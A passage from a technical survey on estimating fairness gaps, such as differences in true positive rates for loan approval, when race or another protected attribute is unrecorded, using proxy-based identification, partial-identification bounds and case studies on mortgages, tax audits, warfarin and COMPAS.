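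McCartan and colleagues propose sorting surnames into groups that roughly match national origins, and assuming only that surnames don't matter within a group. White applicants named Imai and McCartan could then have different approval rates, but white applicants with different Irish surnames could not. The auditor solves the equations separately for each group, so each group needs surnames whose racial mixes differ. In our example, a surname is either on the list or off it, so the list could not both identify national origins and leave enough variation to solve the equations.

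For North Carolina, McCartan and colleagues built nine surname groups from birthplaces in the 1930 census and a separate list of about 3,000 Asian surnames. Within race and place, the groups predicted party registration, but most correlations were around 0.01. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at most.

This is good evidence that national origin did not distort the Black–White comparison much. It is weaker evidence for Asian voters, because fewer than 8% of the voters in the file were neither White nor Black, and the surname groups are crude. The South Asian group includes Patel and Gupta, but its two most common surnames are Wilson and Thomas. An auditor whose applicants include many people of Asian origin would need a better surname list. Even with surname groups, the method still fails if the lender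 responds to individual surnames, since two applicants in the same group could then have different chances of approval because of their names.

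## Recovering the attribute's distribution from several proxies

BIRDiE requires the probability of each group at each value of the proxy, and for many proxies no table lists those probabilities. For example, the census doesn't record how often a reviewer guesses someone's group correctly, and an auditor can't work it out from a file in which nobody has stated their group. She can still recover the lender's 20-point gap if she has several proxies that are related to one another only because each reflects group.

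### Seven numbers and seven unknowns

The lender's file contains three variables that depend on the hidden group: the decision Ŷ, the reviewer's guess S and the first name Z. As before, we consider only the 1,000 applicants who would repay, and assume that the three variables are independent within each group.

Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations. Their frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: group 1's share of the would-be repayers, and the rates of approval, S=1 and Z=1 in each group. With only two views, there would be three free numbers for five unknowns.

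Since the views are unrelated within each group, any association between them in the whole file comes from mixing the two groups. Write p for group 1's share. The covariance of two views is the share of people with both, minus the product of the two separate shares, and it equals

p(1 − p) × (difference between the groups in the first view) × (difference in the second view).

For the lender, the covariance is −0.0336 between decision and guess, −0.0240 between decision and name, and 0.0840 between guess and name. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the differences in S and Z and leaves p(1 − p) × gap² = 0.0096. If the auditor knows from another source that p is 40%, the squared gap is 0.0096 / 0.24 = 0.04, so the gap is 20 points in one direction or the other. If she doesn't know p, she can get the missing equation from how often all three views occur together.

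These equations are not linear, so having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a single solution. Hu (2008), in *Identification and estimation of nonlinear models with misclassification error using instrumental variables*, makes this point about misclassified categories in general and introduces a matrix calculation that finds the solution directly. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, study a different variable, an unmeasured common cause of a treatment and its outcome. They give conditions under which proxies for it are enough to recover the treatment's effect, with or without an external study.

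*Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) is the work closest to our problem. It estimates the effect of an unobserved treatment, such as whether people really wore masks, using a surrogate (what people report) and a weaker proxy (whether they own masks). We can treat group as the hidden treatment and the lender's decision as the outcome. Estimating a causal effect would also require that group and decision share no unrecorded causes, but an auditor who only wants each group's true positive rate can drop that assumption.

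### The calculation for the lender

The auditor first divides the would-be repayers by decision and name, then does the same for those whom the reviewer placed in group 1.

| | Z=1 | Z=0 | Z=1 and S=1 | Z=0 and S=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.264 | 0.456 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Refused | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.048 |

Call the left half of this table T and the right half T₁. The matrix that turns each column of T into the matching column of T₁ is

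T₁T⁻¹ = [−0.32, 1.68; −0.28, 1.22],

where the semicolon separates the two rows.

Each column of T mixes people from group 1, of whom the lender approves 60% and refuses 40%, with people from group 0, of whom it approves 80% and refuses 20%. Whatever the lender decided, 80% of people in group 1 and 10% of people in group 0 have S=1. The matrix would therefore multiply a column containing only group 1 by 0.8 and a column containing only group 0 by 0.1. So the auditor looks for columns that the matrix rescales without changing their proportions. These are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues.

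The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.1. For the first, the eigenvector is (0.6, 0.4), since

−0.32 × 0.6 + 1.68 × 0.4 = 0.48 and −0.28 × 0.6 + 1.22 × 0.4 = 0.32,

which is 0.8 times the column we started with. For the second, it is (0.8, 0.2). An eigenvector can have any length, but each group's approval and refusal rates must add up to 1, which fixes it. The eigenvalues are thus the reviewer's rates of S=1 in the two groups, and the eigenvectors contain the lender's approval rates, 60% and 80%. The remaining unknowns follow easily. For example, the overall approval rate of 72% equals 60% × p + 80% × (1 − p), so p is 40%.

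With more than two groups, the proxies need more categories. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025), in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*, trace these calculations to a theorem that Kruskal proved in 1977. For each view, let k be the largest number such that any k of the groups have linearly independent distributions of that view. With R groups, the solution is unique, apart from the labels, if

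2R + 2 ≤ k₁ + k₂ + k₃.

With two groups, the left side is 6, so all three views must differ between the groups. With the six census categories that BISG uses, the left side is 14. A yes-or-no decision contributes at most 2, so the other two views must contribute 6 each, which requires at least six categories in each. The decision contributes 2 only if no two groups have the same approval rate.

Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser contrast this approach with bridge equations, a popular alternative that corrects for a hidden common cause without recovering its distribution. A bridge equation can identify the effect of a treatment, but in general it can't identify how the outcome varies with the hidden variable. Equal opportunity concerns that variation, because the hidden variable here is the protected group.

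### Which group is which

The calculation finds two sets of rates but does not show which set belongs to group 1. If we swap the labels, group 1 makes up 60% of the would-be repayers, the lender approves 80% of them, and the reviewer places only 10% of them in group 1. These rates fit the data equally well, so the auditor knows that the gap is 20 points but not which group it disadvantages.

To settle this, she has to assume that S is a surrogate, meaning that it beats random guessing. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen list four versions of the assumption, any one of which is enough. One is that the surrogate's error rates in the two groups add up to less than 100% (here they add up to 30%). Another is that most people with S=1 belong to group 1, which can fail for a small group even if the surrogate is good. If group 1 were 5% of the would-be repayers, only 30% of the people with S=1 would belong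 to it. Similarly, one of Hu's conditions is that people are always more likely to tell the truth than to misreport.

If the auditor does the calculation separately for each age, the condition has to hold at every age. A reviewer who got the group wrong for most older applicants would reverse the sign of the estimated gap at those ages.

### The method fails when the lender is fair

Finding T⁻¹ involves dividing by the determinant of T, which is −0.024. The determinant is also the covariance between decision and name, so it equals p(1 − p) × gap × difference in Z, or 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) × 0.5. If the lender approves both groups equally often, the determinant is zero and T has no inverse. The method therefore can't estimate anything when equal opportunity holds exactly, which is a weakness for a fairness audit.

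Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen rule out this case by assumption, but note that it is testable. If the gap is zero and the views are independent within each group, the decision is unrelated to both S and Z in the whole file, which an auditor can check before she starts. Small gaps are harder to deal with. With 1,000 would-be repayers, the standard error of the determinant is about 0.007, so she couldn't distinguish a 5-point gap, which would make the determinant −0.006, from no gap. She would need about 16,000 would-be repayers to estimate that determinant with the same relative precision as the lender's with 1,000.

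A third proxy, V, can replace the decision in the calculation. Suppose V is the language in which an applicant reads the lender's website, with V=1 for 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. The determinant is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.036, however the lender behaves. From the three proxies, the auditor can calculate group 1's share and how often S is right in each group. She can then calculate the probability of group 1 at each value of S, which she previously had to know in advance, and solve the two equations for the approval rates. If the lender approves 72% of each group, she finds an approval rate of 72% at both values of S and a gap of zero between the groups.

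She might also avoid the problem without a third proxy by using all applicants and treating repayment and approval together as one view, as she could with surnames. A fair lender then causes no difficulty as long as the groups repay at different rates, but the same extra requirements apply.

### When the lender reads a proxy

Suppose the lender considers only first names, approving 48% of people with Z=1 and 88% of people with Z=0. The true positive rates are still 60% for group 1 and 80% for group 0, because 70% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have Z=1. But the three views are now independent given the name, so the calculation separates people by name instead of by group. It gives approval rates of 48% and 88%, a gap of 40 points, twice the true gap. The surrogate condition doesn't reveal the error, because S=1 is more common among people with Z=1. The auditor's one warning is that the estimated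 rate of Z=1 is 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

If the lender responds to names only slightly, she gets no such warning. Suppose that within each group its approval rate is 10 points lower for people with Z=1, and that the overall rates for the two groups are still 60% and 80%. The calculation then gives a gap of 26 points and puts the rates of Z=1 at 79% and 13%, which look reasonable.

Dependence between the two proxies causes an error in the other direction. If the reviewer sees the first name and is 10 points more likely to guess group 1 when Z=1, the calculation gives a gap of 18 points. It also overstates the reviewer's accuracy, putting the rates of S=1 at 84% and 7% instead of 80% and 10%.

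In all these cases the seven unknowns fit the seven numbers perfectly, so the auditor can't detect a violation from the fit and has to choose the views carefully. A BISG label and a surname list, for instance, are not separate views, because BISG uses the surname. Selecting people who would repay can also make a name and an address dependent, as we saw earlier. Using a third proxy in place of the decision also helps. If S, Z and V are independent within each group, the lender can use Z or V without biasing the result, because only S has to be unrelated to the decision.

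### Replacing the group indicator

If group were recorded, the auditor would count approvals among people with A=a. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen replace the missing indicator 1[A=a] with a function of the two proxies. Write s₁ and s₀ for the rates of S=1 in the two groups, and z₁ and z₀ for the rates of Z=1. For group 1, the function is

m₁(S, Z) = [(S − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)] × [(Z − z₀) / (z₁ − z₀)].

Each factor averages 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. Because S and Z are independent within each group, the product of the factors has the same averages. Swapping the subscripts gives the weight for group 0. In the lending example, the weights are as follows.

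| Proxies | People | Approved | Weight for group 1 | Weight for group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S=1, Z=1 | 236 | 144 | 2.06 | 0.17 |
| S=1, Z=0 | 144 | 96 | −0.51 | −0.40 |
| S=0, Z=1 | 164 | 120 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| S=0, Z=0 | 456 | 360 | 0.06 | 1.60 |

Multiplying the counts by the weights for group 1 and summing gives 240 approvals among 400 people, an approval rate of 60%. The weights for group 0 give 480 approvals among 600 people, or 80%.

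Some weights are negative and others exceed 1, so we can't interpret them as probabilities of membership. They only need to average 1 in one group and 0 in the other, both among approved people and among refused people. Guo and colleagues use the same idea for a hidden outcome, but the formula of theirs that resembles a majority vote uses three proxies instead of two.

Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen combine the weights with a model of the outcome. In our notation, with X for background variables such as age, their estimate for group a is the average over would-be repayers of

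tₐ(X) + mₐ(S, Z) × [Ŷ − tₐ(X)] / P(A=a | X),

where tₐ(X) is the approval rate of group a's would-be repayers with those background variables. The weights now use the rates of S=1 and Z=1 at each value of X. The estimate is triply robust, which means that it approaches the right answer in a large sample if any one of these sets of models is correct:

1. the models for S and for approval
2. the models for Z and for approval
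3. the models for S, for Z and for group membership given X.

This formula averages over the ages of all would-be repayers, so it removes differences in age between the groups. In our earlier example of a lender that favours people who apply at a branch, it would give 63% for group 1 and 78% for group 0. This 15-point gap leaves out the 5 spurious points that come from age. To get the full 20-point gap, an auditor can calculate the weights at each age and divide weighted approvals by weighted people, as we did with the table.

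### Estimating the weights

The auditor doesn't know the rates in these formulas because they all involve the hidden group. She could estimate the frequency of each combination of views and then solve the equations for them. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen warn that this is unstable, because small errors in the frequencies can produce impossible answers, including probabilities that are not real numbers.

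The algorithm instead starts with rough values for all seven unknowns and improves them together. For example, it builds a substitute for the group indicator from S and Ŷ to update the rate of Z=1 in group 1, and from Z and Ŷ to update the rate of S=1. After each update, a regression smooths the rates over the background variables, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the rates stop changing. It works with log-odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Sometimes it fails to converge and must restart from new values.

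The final estimate tolerates moderate errors in these rates because its error depends mainly on the products of pairs of those errors. Two errors of 5% would contribute about a quarter of a percent. But computing the substitutes that contain Ŷ requires dividing by the difference in approval rates, so the algorithm still fails when that difference is close to zero.

### Simulations and an Alzheimer's study

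Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen simulated data in which the surrogate matched the true treatment about 82% of the time. The table shows the results for a yes-or-no outcome. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Sample size | Bias of the new estimator | Bias when the surrogate stands in for the treatment | Coverage of the new estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.7 points | 12.7 points | 95.1% |
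| 1,000 | −0.5 points | 12.6 points | 93.7% |
| 2,000 | −0.3 points | 12.5 points | 93.4% |

As expected, a larger sample did not improve the naive estimate. With a continuous outcome, the naive estimate had a bias of about −0.31, while the new estimate had a bias between 0.02 and 0.04. The new estimate's bias did not clearly shrink when the sample grew from 1,000 to 2,000 people, so it probably comes from the estimated rates rather than from chance.

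These conditions were favourable. We calculate from the simulation's formulas that the true effect on the yes-or-no outcome was about 33 points. The proxy Z was also stronger than in our lending example. Its rates differed by about 70 points between the treated and the untreated, compared with 50 between our two groups. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about small gaps, or about proxies that are not quite independent.

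Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen also estimate how much Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, using data on 1,172 people from an American research project. They treat the disease itself as hidden because a diagnosis can be wrong. The surrogate is whether a person lost any points on a standard test when asked to recall three objects, and the proxy is whether they lost any when asked the time and place. The diagnosis would have been a poor surrogate because doctors base it partly on such test scores.

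| | New estimator, loss in mm³ (95% interval) | Regression on diagnosis, loss in mm³ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 (1,487 to 1,816) | 1,162 (976 to 1,347) |
| Men | 1,345 (1,173 to 1,518) | 971 (793 to 1,151) |

We would expect these larger estimates if diagnostic errors hide part of the effect. But nobody knows these people's true disease status, so the study can't show which estimates are closer to the truth. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen support the independence assumption with evidence that recall and orientation depend on different parts of the hippocampus. We are not fully convinced, because someone with more advanced Alzheimer's is more likely to lose points on both questions and to have a small hippocampus. The method might then separate severe cases from everyone else instead of the sick from the healthy.

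An auditor of a lender faces the same risk. If the three views depend mainly on whether an applicant is a recent immigrant, the recovered groups will be recent immigrants and everyone else, even if the auditor labels them as racial groups.

### The direct, indirect and spurious parts

The same substitution should work for the counterfactual error rates. We know of no published estimator for this case, so we derive one below from published results.

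The weighted estimator of R(a, a′, a″) contains the indicator 1[Aᵢ=a′, Yᵢ=1] only once. We replace it with

1[Yᵢ=1] · m_a′(Sᵢ, Zᵢ, Cᵢ),

where m_a′ uses the rates of S=1 and Z=1 at each value of C. The probabilities of group membership in the estimator come from the same calculation as those rates. In the branch example, where weighting by S gave only about half of the indirect and spurious parts, the estimates now approach the true values of −10 and −5 points in a large sample.

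The estimator still needs the explanation criterion. It also needs S, Z and the mediator W to be independent of one another among would-be repayers of the same group and background, so that the substitute averages 1 in group a′ and 0 in the other group at every value of W. Otherwise, the estimator might give people who apply at a branch too much or too little weight.

Under these assumptions, the mediator can replace the decision as the third view. In the branch example, 25% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 apply at a branch, so the calculation works even if the lender approves both groups equally often.

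If the proxies do depend on the mediator, the auditor could estimate their rates separately at each value of W and C. This would require S, Z and the decision to be independent given group, W and C. But if a blind classifier uses only W and C, its decision gives no further information about group once W and C are fixed, so auditing a blind lender this way always requires a third proxy.

Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the substitution is valid for a broad class of effects, including the effect of treatment on the treated, which averages one group's outcomes over the background variables of the other. R(a, a′, a″) has the same form when a′ and a″ differ, with the classifier's output f(a, W, C) as the outcome. In *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification*, Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026) give a more general recipe. They start from an equation that would estimate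 the quantity if nothing were hidden, then replace each hidden variable with weights built from its proxies. They also cite Egami and Shin, who show that using more than three proxies can make the estimates more precise.

The method allows several hidden variables, which helps when a lender's file lacks both group and the repayment of refused applicants. But each hidden variable needs its own three proxies, and the hidden variables must be independent of one another given the recorded data other than the proxies. Group and repayment probably violate this independence condition, since group can affect repayment through unrecorded savings. The auditor could instead treat the four combinations of group and repayment as the values of one hidden variable. Kruskal's condition then requires the three values of k to add up to at least 10, but with three yes-or-no proxies they add up to at most 6.

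Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, solve the opposite problem, where the treatment is recorded but the mediator is not. They show that two suitable proxies for the mediator are enough to separate direct from indirect effects if there are no hidden common causes. Their method uses bridge equations, so it doesn't recover the mediator's distribution. It could help an auditor who knows each applicant's group but not their income, although restricting the analysis to applicants who would repay might violate its assumptions.

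### Latent variables learned by neural networks

*Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2021) uses a neural network to construct the hidden variable from all the available features, in order to train a fair classifier without group labels. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses each person's data into a few numbers, and a second (the decoder) is trained to reconstruct the data from them. We call these numbers L, for latent variable.

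The method starts from a causal graph that experts supply. The background variables C do not depend on group, while the mediators W and the true outcome Y do. For the Adult dataset, with gender as the hidden attribute, C contains race, age and native country, and W contains education, type of work and the remaining features. The graph has arrows from C and L to both W and Y, and L also determines gender.

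Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder computes a distribution for L from C, W and Y, and the decoder reconstructs W and Y from C and L. Since the decoder already receives C, L should contain only what C can't explain. The training objective has three parts:

reconstruction error + λ₁ × (distance of L from a standard normal distribution) + λ₂ × (dependence between L and C).

The last term is necessary because information about C leaks into L in practice. The term uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of L and any function of C. On Adult, this correlation was 0.82 without the term and 0.23 with it. Men and women also separated much more clearly in a plot of L when the term was included.

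In the second stage, a classifier learns to predict Y from C and W, with a penalty for dependence between its predictions and L. For equalized odds, the penalty applies separately to people with Y=1 and people with Y=0, though applying it only to people with Y=1 would be enough for equal opportunity. Once trained, the classifier doesn't need L to make predictions.

On Adult, the classifier without a penalty gave one gender favourable predictions at 29.5% of the other's rate. A strong penalty raised this to 83.1%, with a small loss of accuracy. Grari and colleagues also used a dataset on credit default, and compared their classifier with others trained without the protected attribute. At the same level of fairness, theirs was more accurate on both datasets, except at some very low levels. A method that used the real attribute did even better.

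This is good evidence that L contains information about gender, but L can contain much else. The first stage trains L to capture anything that helps to reconstruct education, work and income beyond what race, age and native country explain, which would include ambition, health and family wealth. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that if race were missing from the data, L would probably contain information about it too. Under its assumptions, the three-view calculation has a unique solution, except for which group gets which label. An autoencoder of this kind generally does not. If L consists of several numbers, rotating them leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation and reconstruct the data equally well, so no particular number has to represent gender.

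This matters less for a developer. Grari and colleagues prove that if L contains the protected attribute, the predictions depend on L at least as strongly as on the attribute. Predictions that are independent of L are therefore independent of the attribute too. But the classifier may also discard legitimate information, which reduces its accuracy. They found that L worked better with five numbers for the Adult data and three for the credit data than with one, even though the attribute has only two values.

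An auditor can't use the result in the same way, because strong dependence between a lender's decisions and L might come from ambition or wealth rather than the protected attribute. L also doesn't divide applicants into two groups whose approval rates she could compare. Grari and colleagues themselves needed the recorded attribute to measure how fair their classifiers were.

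## Bounds when the assumptions cannot be defended

To recover the lender's 20-point gap exactly, an auditor has to assume that some proxy carries no information about the decision within a group. She can't defend that assumption if, for example, a loan officer may have formed the same impression of an applicant as the reviewer did. But she can still work out which gaps are compatible with her data, which is called partial identification. The result is a range that doesn't shrink to a point however large the sample. In this section, the gap is group 0's true positive rate minus group 1's, so a positive gap means group 1 does worse.

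### Two datasets that nobody can join

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers an auditor with two datasets. The first contains decisions, true outcomes and proxies, but not group membership. The second contains proxies and group membership, as census tables do, but no decisions. The auditor cannot match individuals across the two datasets.

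They prove that the true positive rate gap is unidentified if, at some values of the proxies, both groups are present and all four combinations of repayment and decision occur. The auditor can get a single answer only with proxies that perfectly predict either group or the combination of repayment and decision, or with an extra assumption such as the one behind weighting.

Computing the range takes only arithmetic. Suppose first that the auditor knows P(A=1 | S, Y=1), the share of would-be repayers who belong to group 1, for each value of the reviewer's guess S. For the 380 people with S=1, she knows the totals in this table but not the four numbers inside it.

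| Would-be repayers with S=1 | Group 1 | Group 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 240 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 140 |
| Total | 320 | 60 | 380 |

Of the 380 people with S=1, 320 belong to group 1. The lender approved 240 of the 380 and refused 140, so between 180 and 240 members of group 1 have loans. Of the 620 people with S=0, 80 belong to group 1. The lender approved 480 of the 620 and refused 140, so anywhere from none to all of the 80 may have loans. In total, the lender approved between 180 and 320 of group 1's 400 would-be repayers, or 45% to 80%.

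Group 0 has the rest of the 720 approvals. If group 1's rate is 45%, group 0's is 90% and the gap is 45 points. If group 1's rate is 80%, group 0's is 66.7% and the gap is −13.3 points. Both the true gap of 20 points and a gap of zero lie between these limits.

In general, if n people share a proxy value, g of them belong to group 1 and the lender approved k, then the number of approved members of group 1 lies between

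max(0, g + k − n) and min(g, k).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The range they give is sharp, meaning that it contains exactly the gaps that fit the data.

The distance between the two limits equals the smallest of four counts: members of group 1, members of group 0, approvals and refusals. For S=1 the smallest is 60 (group 0), and for S=0 it is 80 (group 1). An auditor can therefore tell in advance whether a second proxy will help, because it brings the limits closer together only if splitting people by that proxy changes which of the four counts is smallest.

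The first name, Z, hardly does this. Among people with S=0 and Z=1, there are 56 members of group 1 but only 44 refusals, so at least 12 of the 56 must have loans. Nothing else changes, and the range becomes −13.3 to 40 points.

### When the probabilities ignore repayment

Census tables don't show who would repay a loan, so they can't supply P(A | S, Y=1). The general formulas from Kallus and colleagues need only P(A | S), the group shares among all applicants. Of the lender's 1,500 applicants, 570 have S=1 and 930 have S=0. Group 1 includes 480 of the applicants with S=1 and 120 of those with S=0. The same limits now apply to each combination of repayment and decision.

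| | S=1 | Of these, in group 1 | S=0 | Of these, in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 240 | 150 to 240 | 480 | 0 to 120 |
| Would repay, refused | 140 | 50 to 140 | 140 | 0 to 120 |

Group 1's true positive rate is highest when it has as many of the approvals and as few of the refusals as possible, which gives 360 / (360 + 50) = 87.8%. It is lowest in the opposite case, which gives 150 / (150 + 260) = 36.6%. Group 0's rates in the same two cases are 61.0% and 96.6%, so the gap lies between −26.8 and 60.0 points. This range is much wider than before because the auditor no longer knows how many would-be repayers belong to each group, but she also no longer treats general race probabilities as exact for would-be repayers.

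She also has to allow for sampling error. Kallus and colleagues derive confidence intervals that cover the whole range with at least the stated probability. One condition is that the two numbers inside "min" differ at every proxy value. The lending example violates this condition because, of the 144 people with S=1 and Z=0, 96 belong to group 1 and the lender approved 96. When the two numbers are equal, chance errors in either tend to make the estimated upper limit too low.

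### Smoothness assumptions

An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that people with similar proxy values are similar in other ways. Kallus and colleagues formalise this by limiting how much P(A | Ŷ, Y, Z) can change between nearby values of Z.

Suppose two neighbouring income bands each contain 50 applicants from each group who would repay, and the lender approves 50 of these 100 people in the lower band and 90 in the higher one. Without further assumptions, group 1's approval rate could be anything from 40% to 100%, so the gap between the groups' rates could reach 60 points in either direction. Now suppose that group 1's share of the approved applicants differs by at most 10 points between the bands, and that its share of the refused does too. The gap can then be at most 17 points in either direction.

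The tolerance is hard to choose. We can tell from the data that a tolerance is too small if no population fits both datasets, but we can't tell whether it is large enough. In their mortgage study, Kallus and colleagues used the smallest tolerance that was consistent with the data. In our example the smallest is zero, which forces the gap to be zero whatever the lender did. We would treat a result that depends on the smallest tolerance as an optimistic case, and report how the range grows as the tolerance increases.

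### Mortgages and warfarin

The mortgage study used a random sample of 14,903 American applications made in 2011 and 2012 by White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. It took the relationship between race and the proxies (county, income, or both) from the full set of such applications. Since the file had no record of defaults, Kallus and colleagues could study only the gap in approval rates. The file did record race, so they could check the results.

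Every range comparing one racial group with the rest contained the true gap, but all the ranges were wide and included zero. Sampling error added little to their width. County separated the races better than income did, adding income to county barely helped, and none of the proxies predicted approval well. With the smoothness assumption, the range based on income alone suggested that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. It did not show whether White applicants or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants had the higher rate.

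The second study did measure true positive rates, using data on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Doctors had found each patient's correct dose by adjusting it over several weeks. Y=1 meant that a patient needed more than 35 mg a week, and Ŷ=1 meant that a regression model recommended more than 35 mg. The researchers used half of the patients as the dataset without race and the other half as the dataset with it. The proxies were variants of two genes, the patient's other medicines, or both.

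With the genetic proxies, the whole range for Asian patients lay below zero, so the model recognised the need for a high dose less often in them than in other patients. Adding the other medicines also showed that the true positive rate was higher for Black patients than for the rest. No set of proxies established the direction of the gap between White and Black patients.

These ranges were narrower because the genes predict both race and the correct dose. If nearly everyone with a certain variant belongs to one group, or needs a low dose and gets that recommendation, people with that variant add little to the width of the range. Lenders rarely have proxies this good. A surname may predict race well for some applicants, but it probably predicts repayment poorly.

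### Two estimators with opposite errors

An auditor can make assumptions about the direction of the errors instead of allowing every possible population. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines two estimates, the weighted gap and the slope from a regression of the outcome on each person's probability b of belonging to group 1.

For the lender, let R=1 mean refusal, so that group 1's excess of refusals among would-be repayers is the same 20-point gap. In a large sample,

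weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(R, A | b)] / Var(A)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(R, b | A)] / Var(b).

If both average covariances are positive or zero, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The first covariance is positive when members of group 1 are refused more often than members of group 0 with the same probability b. The second covariance is positive when, within a group, people who look more like members of group 1 are refused more often. For the lender, weighting gives 10 points, as before, and the regression gives 20, the true gap, because S is unrelated to approval within each group.

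This bracket can still contain the true gap under some violations of that independence. Suppose that, within each group, the lender's approval rate is five points lower for people with S=1 than for people with S=0, while the groups' overall rates stay at 60% and 80%. The estimates become 11.7 and 23.5 points, which still enclose the true gap of 20 points. If the rate is instead five points higher for people with S=1, the estimates become 8.2 and 16.5 points, and both are too low. The auditor therefore needs to know the sign of the second covariance, even though it need not be zero.

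Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to about 148 million American tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers predicted it from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The overall audit rate was 0.54%. The journal version (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ratios.

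To check the signs, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter records that include race. Both covariances were positive, and there are plausible reasons why. Marriage rates differ by race in ways that names and addresses don't fully capture, and unmarried people may face more audits over the children they claim. Within the Black population, people with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, which can also raise the risk of an audit. We find the bracket convincing, although the check covers only one state and only taxpayers matched to a voter record.

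The sharp bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not establish even the direction of this disparity. Without any proxy, the figures above would be consistent with a gap anywhere from −0.6 to 4.4 points. The result was informative almost entirely because of the two signs.

The study also comes close to measuring equal opportunity, because it compares people with similar true outcomes. The IRS audits some taxpayers at random, and nearly 72,000 of these audits showed how much tax people had underreported. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants within every tenth of the distribution of underreported tax. In simulations, much of the disparity came from the decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of all underpaid tax. A lender could similarly learn about repayment by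 approving a few applicants at random.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the bounds to true positive rates by restricting the whole method, including the probabilities and the two covariances, to people with Y=1. The auditor needs a small sample with recorded group membership to check the signs of the covariances, and uses the full file to compute the two estimates. On voter data, the bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

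An auditor with such a sample could also estimate the gap directly from it. With 200 of the lender's would-be repayers, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the 10-to-20 bracket is more precise. But a small sample may not be enough to determine the signs of the covariances. In the lending example, the second covariance is exactly zero, so its estimated sign would depend on chance.

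### Rebuilding the joint distribution

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) also starts from two incomplete datasets, but its auditor can run the classifier. In its example, a bank has applicants' savings and occupation, and a census gives occupation and ethnicity. The method lists joint distributions of all three variables that fit both sources, runs the classifier on each, and reports the lowest, highest and average gap.

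A joint distribution over three yes-or-no variables consists of eight probabilities. The data impose six separate equations, which leaves two probabilities free. The method tries 100 values of each, so it examines up to 10,000 distributions.

Running the classifier can narrow the range. Suppose the bank approves each applicant in a certain occupation with a probability of 60%, whatever their savings. Both ethnic groups in that occupation then have a 60% chance of approval, but an auditor who saw only the decisions would have to allow for the possibility that one group was approved more often by chance.

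In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap in approval rates, but it was 57 points wide on average. It contained the true gap even when the two sources disagreed about how common each occupation was, although the method can't guarantee this because the true distribution then no longer fits both sources. Averaged over all cases, the mean of the possible gaps was within 0.2 points of the true gap, but it isn't a good estimate for any one lender because the error in individual cases had a standard deviation of 15 points.

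A wide range can still support a conclusion. Ramineni and colleagues compared women's and men's rates of favourable predictions on Adult, the census dataset on incomes. Every possible ratio of the two rates was below 0.8, the level below which American employment guidelines treat a difference as a possible sign of discrimination.

The experiments did not cover true positive rates. Adding repayment as a fourth variable would double the number of unknown probabilities to 16, and each further yes-or-no variable would double it again. Real lenders use many inputs, so they would need a more efficient search.

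### Bayesian ranges for COMPAS

Even when the protected attribute is recorded, hidden common causes can leave the direct, indirect and spurious effects undetermined. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) calculate bounds on these effects in the COMPAS data.

One method first uses a search algorithm and background knowledge to choose a causal graph that allows hidden common causes. It represents each hidden cause as a variable with a limited number of states. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough to reproduce any distribution of the data together with any value of the chosen measure. A sampling algorithm repeatedly draws probabilities for the hidden states, along with causal equations that fit the data, and calculates the measure each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

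The outcome is a risk score above 5 out of 10. The table gives each part's contribution in percentage points, with the sign of the direct part reversed so that the three parts add up to the observed difference.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American minus other defendants | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
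| Men minus women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

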